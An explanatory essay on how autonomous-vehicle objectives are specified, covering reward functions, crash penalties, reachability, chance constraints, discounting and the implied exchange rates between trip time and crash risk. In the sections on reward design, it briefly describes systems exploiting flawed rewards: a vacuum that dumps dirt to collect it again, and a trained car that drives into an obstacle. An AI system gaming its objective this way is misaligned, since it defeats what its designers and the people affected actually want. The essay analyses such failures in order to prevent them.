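# Specifying the objective of an autonomous vehicle: safe arrival, trip time and competing goals

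## What a driving system is asked to do

An autonomous vehicle is a car, van or truck that can drive with nobody at the controls. Its automated driving system is the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving subsidiary, already carries paying passengers in such vehicles and reported more than 200 million driverless miles in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026).

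Every driving system needs an objective, which is a rule for judging whether one way of driving is better than another. Most passengers would say that they want to arrive safely and soon. These goals conflict because higher speeds and smaller gaps in traffic save time but raise the chance of a crash, and a car can avoid all risk only by not driving. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, chief technology officer of Mobileye, which supplies self-driving technology to carmakers, told Berk (2024), in *How Will Self-Driving Cars Learn to Make Life-and-Death Choices?*, that this trade-off is "the one thing that really affects 99% of the moral questions" about autonomous vehicles. The percentage is a figure of speech, but the trade-off arises in nearly every decision a vehicle makes in traffic. Human drivers make it by habit and seldom have to state it, whereas a company that installs the same software in thousands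 of vehicles makes it once for all of them and may later have to explain it to a regulator or a court.

### From sensing to control

Engineers have traditionally split driving among four programs that run in sequence. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) call this a modular pipeline in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. Perception turns signals from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) into a description of the scene, which might include a parked van and a cyclist riding towards it at 5 metres a second. Prediction estimates where other road users will be over the next few seconds. Planning chooses the vehicle's path and speed, and control converts that choice into steering, acceleration and braking.

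Suppose the prediction program gives a 70 per cent chance that the cyclist will swing out to pass the van. The planner can overtake now or hang back for six seconds, which is safer but slower. The objective has to determine whether the added safety is worth six seconds, because better sensing alone cannot settle that.

Guan and colleagues point out that engineers may tune a pipeline's perception program for a detection score that has little to do with good planning. One response is to train the whole chain, from sensor data to a driving action or planned path, as a single end-to-end system. Many of these systems still contain recognisable parts, such as a map of occupied space, so the two designs are not completely distinct.

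Companies still disagree about how far to go in this direction. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, argued that competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems introduces risks. Waymo itself has replaced many specialised programs with fewer, larger models, but it keeps a separate program in the vehicle to check what those models propose.

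### Where the objective enters

Di, Dawid and Muehlheusser, in *When Engineering Meets Economics*, sort driving decisions into three levels. Strategic decisions concern the destination, departure time and route. Tactical decisions concern changing lanes, following other vehicles and merging. Operational decisions concern steering, braking and accelerating. An objective can be introduced at each level, and also when engineers train and test the system.

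Route choice has the simplest objective. A navigation program assigns a score to every stretch of road and searches for the route with the lowest total. If the score is expected minutes, a difficult left turn across fast traffic adds only the delay it causes. If engineers add a penalty for the turn's danger, the program may send the car around the block to avoid it.

A motion planner selects the vehicle's path for the next few seconds. It typically generates candidate paths and scores each one on factors such as closeness to other road users, progress along the route and harshness of braking. The vehicle follows the path with the best score until the planner runs again, a fraction of a second later.

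Training can also supply an objective. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, usually in a simulator, and adjusts itself to collect more reward. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes such a loop, in which the driving model receives rewards or penalties for its actions in simulated traffic. The reward formula still affects how the vehicle drives after training, even if the vehicle's software does not contain it.

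A company also needs an evaluation score to decide whether a new version drives better than the old one. Waymo uses a model called the Critic to examine driving on the road and in simulation for safety, legality, smoothness and comfort. Researchers often use a cruder score, the distance between the path a system proposes and the path a human driver took in the same recorded scene. Guan and colleagues object that this distance often fails to measure collision avoidance, progress or comfort. A team that uses such a score to choose its releases has made the score an objective, even if its stated aims are different.

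Waymo's vehicles have a further objective in the onboard checking program, which tests each proposed path against physical limits and traffic law and acts as a backstop if a path breaks a limit or risks a collision. Neither of the company's two accounts gives the size of the training rewards or the relative weight of comfort and delay, so an outsider can see where the trade-off is made but not how Waymo has set it. The objectives within one vehicle can also conflict. For example, a route program that counts only minutes can commit the car to a junction where a cautious planner will then make it wait.

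### Policies, trajectories and rewards

A few terms make this exact. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) defines them in the notation of reinforcement learning, which also applies to other kinds of planning.

A policy, written π, is a rule that gives the vehicle's action, or probabilities over several actions, in every situation. A trajectory, written τ, is the full sequence of situations and actions from the start of a trip to its end, including the movements of everyone else. The same policy can produce many trajectories because pedestrians and other drivers do not always behave the same way.

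A function *G* gives each trajectory a score, and the score of a policy is the average over the trajectories it may produce, weighted by their probabilities:

*J*(π) = E[*G*(τ)]

The E stands for that weighted average, or expectation. The difference between *G* and *J* matters whenever someone judges driving by its results. A car that runs a red light and meets no traffic has a quick and harmless trajectory despite its bad policy, while a car hit by a falling tree may have been following an excellent policy.

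An attribute is one measured quantity that enters the score, such as minutes or collisions. A reward function *R* scores each step of the trip, and the sum of the rewards is the score of the trajectory:

*G*(τ) = Σ *R*(situation, action, next situation)

If the formula gives −1 for each minute and +50 on arrival, a 20-minute trip scores 30 and a 24-minute trip scores 26. Engineers who work on planning and control tend to minimise a cost function instead, which is the same formula with the sign reversed. Either way, the formula determines which policy is best, and Knox and colleagues stress that even a perfect optimisation method is only as good as the measure it optimises.

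### Objectives learned from human drivers

Many driving systems contain no formula that weighs safety against time, because their developers trained them to copy people. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) defines this method, imitation learning, as learning a policy that closely matches an expert's from recorded trajectories, which are sequences of situations and the actions the expert took in them. Guan and colleagues report that imitation is still the dominant source of training for end-to-end systems.

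A car trained to imitate human drivers has an objective even if nobody wrote one down. Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, observed that a goal can describe a machine's performance without being represented inside the machine. A calculator's square-root program contains no statement of what a good square root is, yet it produces good ones. In an imitating car, the balance between safety and speed comes from the recorded drivers. If they kept a gap of a second and a half on the motorway and drove slightly over the limit, the trained policy will tend to do the same, even if nobody at the company decided that it should.

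The explicit training objective is to stay close to the recorded path, which is an odd goal. Guan and colleagues describe a logged path as one driver's response to one history of events, not necessarily the best one available. A plain distance measure also penalises half a metre of error equally, whether it is towards an empty lane or a cyclist. Once the car strays from the recorded path, it may reach situations that the recorded drivers seldom met, where their example offers little help.

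Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover expert drivers' objective by inferring a reward function that would explain their driving. It then looks for the policy that maximises that function. Di and colleagues suggest that a system that has learned what imperfect drivers were trying to achieve might do it better than they did. They also warn that the inferred incentive may differ from the real one. For example, a driver who slows outside a school may be thinking of children, a speed camera or a bump in the road, and the recording looks much the same in each case.

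In practice, developers have put explicit objectives back. Di and colleagues describe work by Waymo researchers who combined imitation with a simple reward that penalised safety violations, for situations where the human recordings held too few examples. Using data from more than 100,000 miles of urban driving, the combination cut failures in the hardest scenarios by over 38 per cent. Waymo has since moved further from human examples. Its driverless mileage now far exceeds the manual mileage it once relied on heavily, and the Critic picks out poor driving from the driverless record so that the company can generate better alternatives for training. Somebody has to define "poor" and "better", so the standards built into the Critic now set part of the objective that used to come from human drivers' habits.

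### What makes a good trip, and for whom

The standard textbook statement of the task dates from 1995, before any driverless taxi service. Russell and Norvig used an automated taxi as their main example and summarised its goals as a "safe, fast, legal, comfortable trip" together with maximum profits. Their full list covers reaching the correct destination, trip time and cost, fuel, wear, traffic violations, disturbance to other drivers, safety and passenger comfort, and they noted that some of these goals conflict. The third edition of *Intelligent Agents* (2010) kept the list almost word for word but moved the taxi's aims from a column headed "goals" to one headed "performance measure", which suits quantities that vary by degree.

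Knox and colleagues give a similar list for autonomous driving and add the people with a stake in it, from passengers and taxi companies to nearby residents and regulators. The two lists together come to roughly this:

| Attribute | A possible measure | Whose interests it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival | Whether the vehicle reaches the requested place | Passengers; the company selling the trip |
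| Time | Minutes from pick-up to drop-off | Passengers; the company, which can sell more trips per vehicle |
| Collisions | Number and severity, and who suffers the harm | Passengers, pedestrians, cyclists and people in other vehicles |
| Law | Number and gravity of violations | Regulators; road users who rely on predictable conduct |
| Comfort | Acceleration, and jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes) | Passengers |
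| Energy and wear | Fuel or electricity used; repair costs | The vehicle's owner; the public, through pollution |
| Effects on others | Delay to other traffic, blocked lanes, noise | Other drivers, residents, emergency services |

Most rows concern more than one party. A quick trip pleases the passenger and earns the company more. People outside the vehicle also have an interest in its speed because, as Berk notes, a fleet that put safety above everything could slow and snarl the traffic around it. Interests in safety can conflict, since braking hard for a pedestrian protects someone outside the car at some risk to the people inside and behind it. Melissa Cefkin, an anthropologist who has worked with Nissan and Waymo, told Berk that such decisions "become ethical when you think about whose interests are you serving".

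To turn the list into a working objective, a designer has to measure each attribute and then combine the measurements. When measuring, it is easy to omit an attribute or count one twice. Knox and colleagues warn that if a designer rewards progress and forgets the passengers' experience, the car may learn to lurch. Penalizing both collisions and repair bills also distorts the result, because it counts damage to the car twice. On combining the measurements, they had found no research, as of 2021, on measuring how well a scoring formula matches the interests of the people it affects. Those interests also vary by region and business, so there may be no single correct set of weights.

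### Measuring outcomes or prescribing behaviour

Russell and Norvig advise designers to base a machine's performance measure on what they want to happen in the world, not on how they think the machine should behave. Knox and colleagues shorten this to "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them". In Russell and Norvig's example, a vacuum cleaner rewarded for the amount of dirt it picks up can score well by dumping the dirt on the floor and cleaning it up again. Rewarding it for a clean floor removes that incentive.

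Penalising a car for something that careful drivers usually avoid, such as changing lanes, is a tempting mistake. The penalty may well produce steadier driving most of the time, but it also discourages the car from moving over to give room to a pedestrian who is behaving erratically. Such a penalty is an example of reward shaping, which means adding rewards or penalties for behaviour thought to help or hinder, rather than only for the outcomes themselves. Knox and colleagues found reward shaping to be common when they audited published reward functions.

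The advice has limits on the road. Serious crashes are so rare that a program learning only from them would have almost no data, and Di and colleagues note that giving reward only at the end of a task makes learning slow. Some of the wanted behaviour is also easy to specify in advance. Di and colleagues would program a stop at a red light directly, but would judge a merge by its result because merging is hard to specify. Traffic law is a further complication because it mostly prescribes behaviour, such as stopping at a red light even when the crossing is empty. If a community wants compliance for its own sake, then compliance is one of the outcomes and belongs in the measure. This argument does not justify including a preference for the centre of the lane. Knox and colleagues allow exceptions to the rule where the designer can justify them, and it seems right to put that burden on the designer.

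### Four forms of objective, and one trip

Designers have four main ways to combine the attributes.

- A goal to reach divides trajectories into successes, which end safely at the destination, and failures, which do not.
- A weighted sum multiplies each attribute by a price and adds up the results, so that a large enough saving in minutes can outweigh a small increase in risk.
- A limit excludes every plan that breaks a stated condition, whatever the plan would gain, as with the safe distances in Mobileye's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety model.
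- A ranking puts the attributes in order of priority, as a rulebook does for driving rules, and consults a lower one only when plans tie on everything above it.

Real systems mix these forms. Waymo trains with rewards and then checks the result against limits.

Suppose a passenger asks for a ride across a city, and the vehicle has two plans. The fast plan takes 20 minutes and carries a 2-in-a-million chance of a serious crash. The careful plan slows earlier beside parked cars and waits for wider gaps, so it takes 24 minutes and carries a 1-in-a-million chance. The vehicle may also refuse the trip, which removes the risk of a crash on this ride but leaves the passenger where they were. Both plans are lawful, equally comfortable and equal in energy use. A serious crash ends the trip before the passenger reaches the destination.

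In the notation above, the three options have these scores:

*J*(fast) = 0.999998 × *G*(arrival after 20 minutes) + 0.000002 × *G*(crash)

*J*(careful) = 0.999999 × *G*(arrival after 24 minutes) + 0.000001 × *G*(crash)

*J*(refuse) = *G*(parked)

Engineers can estimate the minutes and the probabilities from data, but they have to choose the values of *G* or inherit them from the drivers whose recordings they used. They can also select among the three options by applying a limit or a ranking to the minutes and the probabilities, without assigning a value to a crash.

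## Safe arrival as a goal to be reached

When the objective is simply a goal to reach, a trip succeeds only if the vehicle arrives without a collision. Trip time, comfort and energy use don't affect success unless the designer adds them to the objective.

### Two demands in temporal logic

Temporal logic is a formal language for statements about what happens over time. Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026), in *ScenicRules*, a benchmark for testing driving systems, use it to define most of their 19 driving rules. They need two operators. "Eventually" means that a condition holds at some moment in a stated interval, and "always" means that it holds at every moment in the interval. Safe arrival combines one demand of each kind:

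eventually (the whole vehicle is inside the target region)

always (the vehicle does not overlap any other road user)

The objective needs both the "always" demand, that the car never collides with anything, and the "eventually" demand, that it reaches its destination. A parked car meets the first for as long as it stays parked, provided nobody drives into it, but it never meets the second. A car that hits a cyclist and then drives on to its destination meets only the second.

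A collision breaks the "always" demand at an identifiable moment, but waiting never breaks an "eventually" demand with no deadline, because a car that has stood at the kerb for an hour may still arrive. Chang and colleagues attach a time interval to each rule, which supplies a deadline. In the two-plan example, a 30-minute deadline accepts both the fast plan (20 minutes) and the careful plan (24 minutes), while a 22-minute deadline rejects the careful plan. A deadline is a crude way to express a wish to arrive soon, since it treats a trip one minute late as a complete failure and gives no credit for being early.

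### The probability of arriving

No policy can guarantee safe arrival in traffic, because other people's movements are uncertain. A designer can instead look for the policy most likely to achieve it. Chang and Bansal (2026), in *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs*, call this problem reachability and point out that every task written in linear temporal logic, a standard formal language for specifying tasks, reduces to it.

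The calculation gives the destination a value of 1 and a crash a value of 0, and the trip ends at either. The value of any other state is the average value of the states that may follow it, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a turn has a 90 per cent chance of leading into a quiet street with a value of 0.999999 and a 10 per cent chance of leading into a busy one with a value of 0.999990. The turn has a value of 0.9999981. In the two-plan example, the fast plan has a value of 0.999998, the careful plan 0.999999 and refusing the trip 0.

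A parked car complicates this calculation. Its best value is the higher of two numbers: the value of driving off, which is 0.999999, and the value of staying parked, which equals the best value itself because the car remains in the same state. Any number from 0.999999 to 1 satisfies this equation, so a program that accepts any solution may return the wrong one. Chang and Bansal avoid the problem by requiring that the vehicle cannot remain for ever in any part of the model where the trip is unfinished. Engineers can convert other models to this form by merging each part where the vehicle could do so into a single state.

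Reinforcement learning usually adds a discount factor, γ, which shrinks a reward for every step before it is received. A reward of 1 for reaching the destination after *k* steps is worth γ to the power *k*. Discounting encourages the vehicle to hurry, but it also changes how much risk the vehicle will accept. With γ = 0.99 per minute, arrival after 20 minutes is worth about 0.818 and arrival after 24 minutes about 0.786, so the vehicle would accept a crash risk of nearly 4 per cent to save those four minutes. To favour the careful plan in the example, γ would have to exceed roughly 0.99999975 per minute. Chang and Bansal cite a proof that no general translation from reachability into discounted rewards preserves the best policies, and their own learning method uses no discount.

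### Shortest paths and dead ends

Without a discount or a deadline, the probability of arrival takes no account of time. The standard model that does is the stochastic shortest path problem, in which every step has a cost and the planner looks for the policy that reaches the goal at the lowest expected total. *Risk-Aware Motion Planning and Control under Unknown Dynamics with Hybrid Observations* (2026) gives the usual definition, which in simplified notation is:

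*C*(π) = E[Σ *c*(situation, action, next situation)], summed until arrival

If every minute costs 1, *C*(π) is the expected trip time. Staying parked accumulates cost for ever, so any plan that is certain to arrive is better. Planners can find the best policy by working backwards from the destination, where the remaining cost is 0. At every other state, the best action minimises the cost of the next step plus the average remaining cost after it.

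The method assumes that at least one policy is proper, meaning that it reaches the goal with probability 1, and that every improper policy has an infinite expected cost from at least one starting state. The second assumption rules out problems in which failing has a lower cost than arriving. If the clock stopped at a crash, a car that hit a wall after one minute would have a cost of 1, and a car that arrived after 20 minutes would have a cost of 20.

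On a public road, no policy is proper. A crash is a dead end, a state from which the vehicle can no longer reach its destination. If the clock keeps running after a crash, the cost of that trajectory is infinite, and even a tiny probability of it makes the average infinite:

*C*(fast) = 0.999998 × 20 + 0.000002 × ∞ = ∞

*C*(careful) = 0.999999 × 24 + 0.000001 × ∞ = ∞

Refusing the trip also has infinite cost, so the model provides no way to choose among the three options. *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* (2026) describes the same problem and lists several replacement criteria.

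Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, proposed two ways to repair the model. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a model made of states, actions, probabilities and costs, like the one above. They first showed that dead ends are not a problem if some policy is certain to avoid them from the starting point, as there might be for a robot alone on a test track. A suitable search method then discards the dead ends as their costs grow. If every policy has some chance of reaching a dead end, the designer has to decide whether the penalty for reaching one is finite.

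### A finite penalty for a crash

The simpler repair imposes a penalty *D* for entering a dead end and adds nothing after that. Kolobov and colleagues illustrate it with a fan who remembers on the day of a concert that it is in another city. A business jet would almost certainly arrive in time but is very expensive. An ordinary flight is much cheaper but has a connection the fan might miss. Missing the concert would lose the fan only the price of the ticket, so the fan should take the ordinary flight.

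The penalty can make a state count as worse than a dead end even when the goal can still be reached. Suppose that *D* is 100 and the only available action costs 1.01, with a 99 per cent chance of leading to a dead end and a 1 per cent chance of reaching the goal. The expected cost is 1.01 + 0.99 × 100 = 100.01, which is more than the 100 for a dead end. Raising *D* does not help if the cost of the action rises with it. Kolobov and colleagues therefore let the traveller give up at any point at a cost of *D*, which caps the cost of every state at *D*. Because the traveller can always end the trip by giving up, the problem is again an ordinary stochastic shortest path problem, which existing methods can solve.

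Applied to the two plans, with *D* in minutes and every trip counted at its full length, the repair gives:

*C*(fast) = 20 + 0.000002 × *D*

*C*(careful) = 24 + 0.000001 × *D*

The careful plan scores better once *D* exceeds 4 million minutes, or about 7.6 years. Over a million such trips, it prevents one serious crash on average and takes up 4 million more minutes of passengers' time. A designer who sets *D* below that level has decided that preventing the crash is not worth the delay. Whether 7.6 years is high or low depends on the monetary values that people place on time and on life.

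Designers still use finite penalties. In *Dijkstra as an Oracle for Online Stochastic Shortest Path Navigation* (2026), a simulated robot that bumps into a shelf receives a small penalty and continues. If it enters a cell occupied by a moving obstacle, it goes to a crash state with a fixed penalty.

### Arrival first, time second

The other fix is to treat a dead end as infinitely bad. Kolobov and colleagues use the example of planning an ascent of Mount Everest, where every route carries some risk of death. They rank policies by their probability of reaching the goal. They break ties by expected cost, counting only the trajectories that reach the goal.

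The planner first finds the highest possible probability of arrival from every state and discards all actions that would lower it. It then adjusts the outcome probabilities of the remaining actions to those that apply if the trip succeeds, and solves an ordinary shortest path problem with these actions.

This criterion ranks the careful plan higher because 0.999999 is greater than 0.999998. It would do so even if the careful plan took 24 hours, since no saving in time can make up for a lower chance of arrival. Real plans hardly ever have exactly equal crash probabilities, so trip time would seldom affect the decision. The criterion also requires more precision than engineers are likely to have. If their estimates are accurate to one crash in a million trips, a difference of one in a billion is probably noise, but it would still determine which plan is chosen.

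Kolobov and colleagues prove that every problem of this type has a threshold for the finite penalty *D* above which the two repairs select exactly the same policies. As *D* grows, the expected penalty for even a small loss in the probability of arrival eventually exceeds any time saved. With only the fast and careful plans available, the threshold is 4 million minutes. Adding a plan that takes 60 minutes and has a crash risk of 0.9 in a million raises the threshold to 360 million minutes, or about 685 years, because the new plan takes 36 minutes longer than the careful one but reduces the risk by only 0.1 in a million.

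When the finite penalty is below the threshold, two actions can score equally even if their chances of arrival differ greatly. In an example from the same paper, one action costs 3 and always reaches the goal, while another costs 1 and reaches it half the time. If the penalty *D* is 4, the risky action has an expected cost of 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3, so the two actions tie.

Kolobov and colleagues knew of no principled way to choose a large enough *D*, but found it easy to guess one in practice. On 21 benchmark problems, *D* = 500 gave policies that were best under both criteria, and solving the finite version was at least ten times faster. That experience does not carry over to road traffic, where the differences in risk are much smaller. In the two-plan example, a penalty of 500 minutes would treat the extra one-in-a-million risk as equivalent to 0.03 seconds of travel.

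### The price of refusing a trip

Both repairs treat declining a trip as no better than crashing. The finite penalty *D* applies to giving up as well as to crashing. Suppose that *D* is 10 million minutes, which is high enough to favour the careful plan. The vehicle would then set out on a 24-minute trip unless the probability of a crash was at least about 99.9998 per cent, because staying parked would incur the full penalty. A large penalty makes the vehicle choose the safer way to drive, but gives it almost no reason to stay parked in an ice storm.

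Ranking policies by their probability of arrival has the same effect. Staying parked has no chance of arriving, so a plan with a 1 per cent chance of arriving and a 99 per cent chance of crashing ranks above it. The Everest example has the same flaw. Climbers who place infinite value on their lives would not start the ascent, but the criterion ranks climbing above staying down whenever there is any chance of reaching the top. The concert example avoids this problem because missing the connection and staying at home are equally bad for the fan.

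Knox and colleagues assume a more sensible order for driving, in which a successful trip is better than staying parked and staying parked is better than a crash. A designer can express this by giving refusal its own price, *R*, which is much lower than *D*. The option has to be limited to states in which the vehicle can still stop safely, since otherwise a car about to crash could escape the penalty by "giving up". If *R* is 60 minutes, perhaps because the passenger would need an hour to arrange another ride, the costs are:

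| Crash penalty *D* (minutes) | Fast plan | Careful plan | Refuse | Lowest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 22 | 25 | 60 | Fast |
| 10 million | 40 | 34 | 60 | Careful |
| 100 million | 220 | 124 | 60 | Refuse |

The careful plan becomes better than the fast one at a crash penalty of 4 million minutes, and refusing the trip becomes better than both at 36 million. Without the separate penalty, the careful plan would be best at any penalty of 100 million or more. With it, a large enough crash penalty keeps the car parked even on an ordinary day.

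The same prices give an indifference point, the crash risk at which driving and staying parked are equally good. For a trip of *T* minutes it is:

*p* = (*R* − *T*) / *D*

With *R* at 60 minutes, *D* at 10 million and *T* at 24, the indifference point is 3.6 in a million. If bad weather pushed the careful plan's risk above that, the vehicle should decline the trip. *Dijkstra as an Oracle for Online Stochastic Shortest Path Navigation* similarly applies a timeout penalty, separate from the crash penalty, when the robot takes too long. The values above apply only to the choice before departure, because a car that stops partway through a trip may create new dangers.

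### What counts as arrival

In the models so far, a vehicle either arrives or does not. Knox and colleagues test this assumption by comparing two ride services. One always drops its passengers exactly halfway to their destination, while the other completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start.

A common reward for progress is the fraction of the route covered. This gives an average score of 0.5 both to a service that always stops halfway and to one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest. Knox and colleagues say they would certainly prefer the service that cancels for their own commutes. The probability of arrival matches that preference, because it is 0 for the halfway service and 0.5 for the other.

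Some distance measures rank the services the wrong way round. Chang and colleagues score failure to reach the target mainly by the square of the vehicle's closest distance from it. On a straight 10-kilometre route, the halfway service always stops 5 kilometres short and scores 25. The cancelling service scores 0 on completed trips and 100 on cancelled ones, an average of 50. Lower scores are better, so this measure would rank the halfway service above the cancelling service, even though the halfway service never completes a trip.

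Knox and colleagues reject a yes-or-no test of arrival as too crude. It gives the same score to a car that stops 50 metres from the door because the street is closed and to one that leaves its passenger at the roadside 5 kilometres away. Enlarging the target region would count the nearby stop as an arrival, but the right size depends on the passenger, because 50 metres may be trivial for one person and impassable for another who uses a wheelchair.

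Knox and colleagues suspect that the worst place to leave someone is usually far from both the starting point and the destination. They add that the harm depends on the trip's purpose, since a passenger going to a drug store may need urgent medicine or only want a snack. The vehicle will seldom have this information, though passengers could choose to provide it when arrival is especially important. A designer could also set separate penalties for cancelling a trip and for abandoning a passenger. If a completed trip takes 20 minutes and a cancellation counts as 60, the cancelling service averages 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 60 = 40 minutes. The halfway service's total is 10 minutes of driving plus the penalty for abandoning the passenger, so it is worse whenever that penalty exceeds 30 minutes.

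### A cap on the probability of failure

Later researchers sought a compromise between assigning a penalty to failure and minimising its probability however long the trip takes. Otsubo (2024), in *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability*, argues that policies with the highest chance of arrival can be too conservative, and finds the quickest policy whose probability of failing to arrive stays below a chosen limit, ε.

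In a simulated test, a robot with imperfect steering had to cross a square containing two obstacles. It could take a long way round the first obstacle or a shorter path with less room for error. Otsubo ran each policy 100,000 times. The policy with the highest chance of arrival usually took the long way. It averaged 19.34 steps on successful runs and crashed 9 times. With ε set at 5 per cent, the new policy averaged 16.10 steps and crashed 3,014 times.

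The limit therefore made trips 17 per cent faster but led to over 300 times as many crashes. That is roughly 100 steps saved for each additional crash, or about five trips' worth of travel. In the two-plan example, the plans break even when a crash counts as much as about 170,000 trips' worth of travel. A 5 per cent limit may suit a cheap robot that can be set upright again, but it would be absurd for a taxi. The experiment shows that a limit on failure implicitly sets how much travel time a crash is worth, which designers can calculate and ought to check.

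The result also depends on how the objective treats the costs of failed runs. The 2012 criterion leaves them out, while a later one, which Otsubo also tested, includes them until arrival becomes impossible. Otsubo raised the cost of each step after hitting the outer wall from 1 to 100 and redesigned the policies. The policy based on the 2012 criterion still hit the wall 264 times. The policy based on the later criterion never did, but its collisions with the obstacles rose from 2,764 to 3,083.

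A cap can also make it optimal to choose between policies at random. If the limit in the two-plan example is 1.5 crashes in a million trips, the fast plan exceeds it and the careful plan stays below it. Choosing between them by coin toss meets the limit exactly and cuts the average trip to 22 minutes. Passengers might reasonably object to having their safety depend on a coin toss, and a designer can prevent this by requiring a single fixed policy.

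*Dual Formulation for Chance Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path* (Alyassi and Khonji, 2023) applies a cap on collision risk to highway driving, with one automated vehicle and six human drivers on three lanes. Otsubo's cap covers every failure to arrive, so a vehicle that refuses to move breaks it. The same vehicle would satisfy a cap on collisions alone, so the objective needs something else to make it move. The highway test uses action costs for this purpose, assigning 1 to speeding up, 2 to keeping the same speed, 3 to changing lanes and 4 to slowing down. When the researchers raised the permitted collision risk from 5 to 10 per cent, the cost of the best plan over seven decisions fell by about 7 per cent, from 9.317 to 8.672. Those risk levels are useful for testing an algorithm but far too high for a public road.

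Any such limit must also specify the period it covers. *Non-Gaussian Chance-Constrained Trajectory Planning for Autonomous Vehicles under Agent Uncertainty* (2020) limits the collision probability at each time step, while *Scenario-Based Motion Planning with Bounded Probability of Collision* (2023) sets one limit for the whole planned trajectory. With a limit of one in a million per step, the total risk over a 20-minute trip could reach about 1.2 per cent, because the trip contains 12,000 steps of a tenth of a second. A limit on the planned trajectory also covers only part of the trip, since planners on the road typically look a few seconds ahead. The 2023 paper adds that when the probabilities come from a prediction model, the guarantee applies to the model's estimates. If the model underestimates how often cyclists swerve, the vehicle can exceed its limit on every trip even though its calculations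 show that it has complied.

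## Trip time as a price put on risk

With time and crashes as the only attributes, a weighted sum has this form:

cost = *a* × minutes + *b* × crashes

The ratio *b*/*a* is the exchange rate between them, the number of minutes of travel that count as much as one crash. The finite crash penalty *D* is this ratio with *a* set to 1. Multiplying both weights by the same number changes no decision, so only the ratio matters. An engineer who sets a penalty of 0.1 per second and 100 per crash has made one crash count as much as 1,000 seconds of travel, or about 17 minutes, whether or not anyone calculated the ratio.

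The same rate applies to every decision on the trip. Hanging back behind the cyclist approaching the parked van, for example, adds six seconds to the trip. At 4 million minutes per crash, the rate at which the fast and careful plans tie, six seconds are equivalent to a 1-in-40-million chance of a serious crash, so the car should hang back if overtaking adds more risk than that. At 17 minutes per crash, it should hang back only if overtaking adds a risk of more than 0.6 per cent.

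A car trained to imitate people has no explicit weights on crashes and trip time to divide, but its choices still limit what the rate between them could be. If it takes the careful plan when the fast one is available, it behaves as though a crash counted for more than 4 million minutes. Its choices need not all fit one rate, since the drivers it copies may slow down for a speed camera and then hurry past a row of parked vans.

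Benchmark scores also weigh driving goals against each other. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) points out that the benchmark of CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, deducts nearly as much for running a red light as for hitting another vehicle. The nuPlan benchmark, built from recorded drives, does not penalize running red lights and strongly rewards progress.

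### Impatience in step penalties and discount factors

Reward functions for reinforcement learning often penalize time by subtracting a small amount at every step, which adds up quickly because the steps are short. One reward that Knox and colleagues examined, for learning to drive through a roundabout, deducted 0.1 every tenth of a second and 10 for a collision, so a car lost as much by standing still for ten seconds as by hitting something. The same reward also added the car's speed in metres per second at each step, up to a maximum of 5. A car receiving that maximum offset the collision penalty in about a fifth of a second.

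*Balancing Progress and Safety* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2025) describes a car whose road is blocked by an obstacle. A human driver would wait for as long as the obstacle stayed there, but a trained car may drive into it, because the accumulated penalty for waiting can exceed the penalty for the collision. Under the reward the paper proposes, an overlong trip ends without any penalty, so a car waiting for a gap at a junction has no reason to force its way in.

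Discounting is a less visible form of impatience. With a discount factor γ, a reward loses half its value after ln 0.5 / ln γ steps, so the effect of a given factor depends on how long a step lasts. These combinations all come from the publications in the audit by Knox and colleagues:

| Discount factor per step | Length of step | Delay that halves a reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 seconds | 0.7 seconds |
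| 0.99 | 0.1 seconds | 7 seconds |
| 0.99 | 0.4 seconds | 28 seconds |
| 0.99 | 2 seconds | 138 seconds |

*Beyond Policy Support* (2026), for example, still uses the second combination to train driving policies from recorded data. Discounting would multiply a reward for arriving 20 minutes from now by about 10⁻⁵², which is effectively zero, so the policy has to learn to reach the destination from rewards for progress along the route. Discounting also shrinks penalties. With a factor of 0.9 per tenth of a second, a penalty of 100 for a crash ten seconds ahead counts as less than 0.003 now, and almost any immediate gain outweighs it.

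Discounting can also protect against the blocked-road failure, because it limits the total penalty for an endless wait. A penalty of *c* per step adds up to at most *c*/(1 − γ). The roundabout car chose an action every 0.4 seconds and received a penalty of 0.4 each time it stood still, so with γ = 0.99 the total for an endless wait was 40, four times the collision penalty. Had the penalty been 0.01 per step, the total would have been at most 1, and hitting the obstacle would have scored worse than waiting.

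Knox and colleagues left discounting out of their own calculations. For tasks with a definite end, the standard view is that the true objective has no discount, and researchers add one mainly because it helps their learning methods.

### The crash risk at which driving and parking tie

An exchange rate of so many minutes per crash is hard to judge by eye. Knox and colleagues instead calculate the indifference point. If *p* is the chance that a trip ends in a crash, driving and staying parked tie when:

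*G*(parked) = (1 − *p*) × *G*(arrival) + *p* × *G*(crash)

Solving for *p* gives:

*p* = [*G*(arrival) − *G*(parked)] / [*G*(arrival) − *G*(crash)]

The top line is what the car gains by arriving instead of staying put, and the bottom line is the whole distance between arriving and crashing. (Knox and colleagues solve for the chance of success, which is 1 − *p*.) To turn the result into a distance, they assume that a crash happens halfway along the route. Each crash then goes with (1 − *p*)/*p* completed trips and half of another:

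kilometres per crash = [(1 − *p*)/*p* + 0.5] × trip length

Suppose that arrival scores +1, staying parked 0 and a crash −10, on trips of 10 kilometres. Then *p* is 1/11, or ten completed trips for every crash, and the distance per crash is 10.5 × 10 = 105 kilometres. Under this reward, a car that crashes every 110 kilometres has a higher expected score than one that stays parked.

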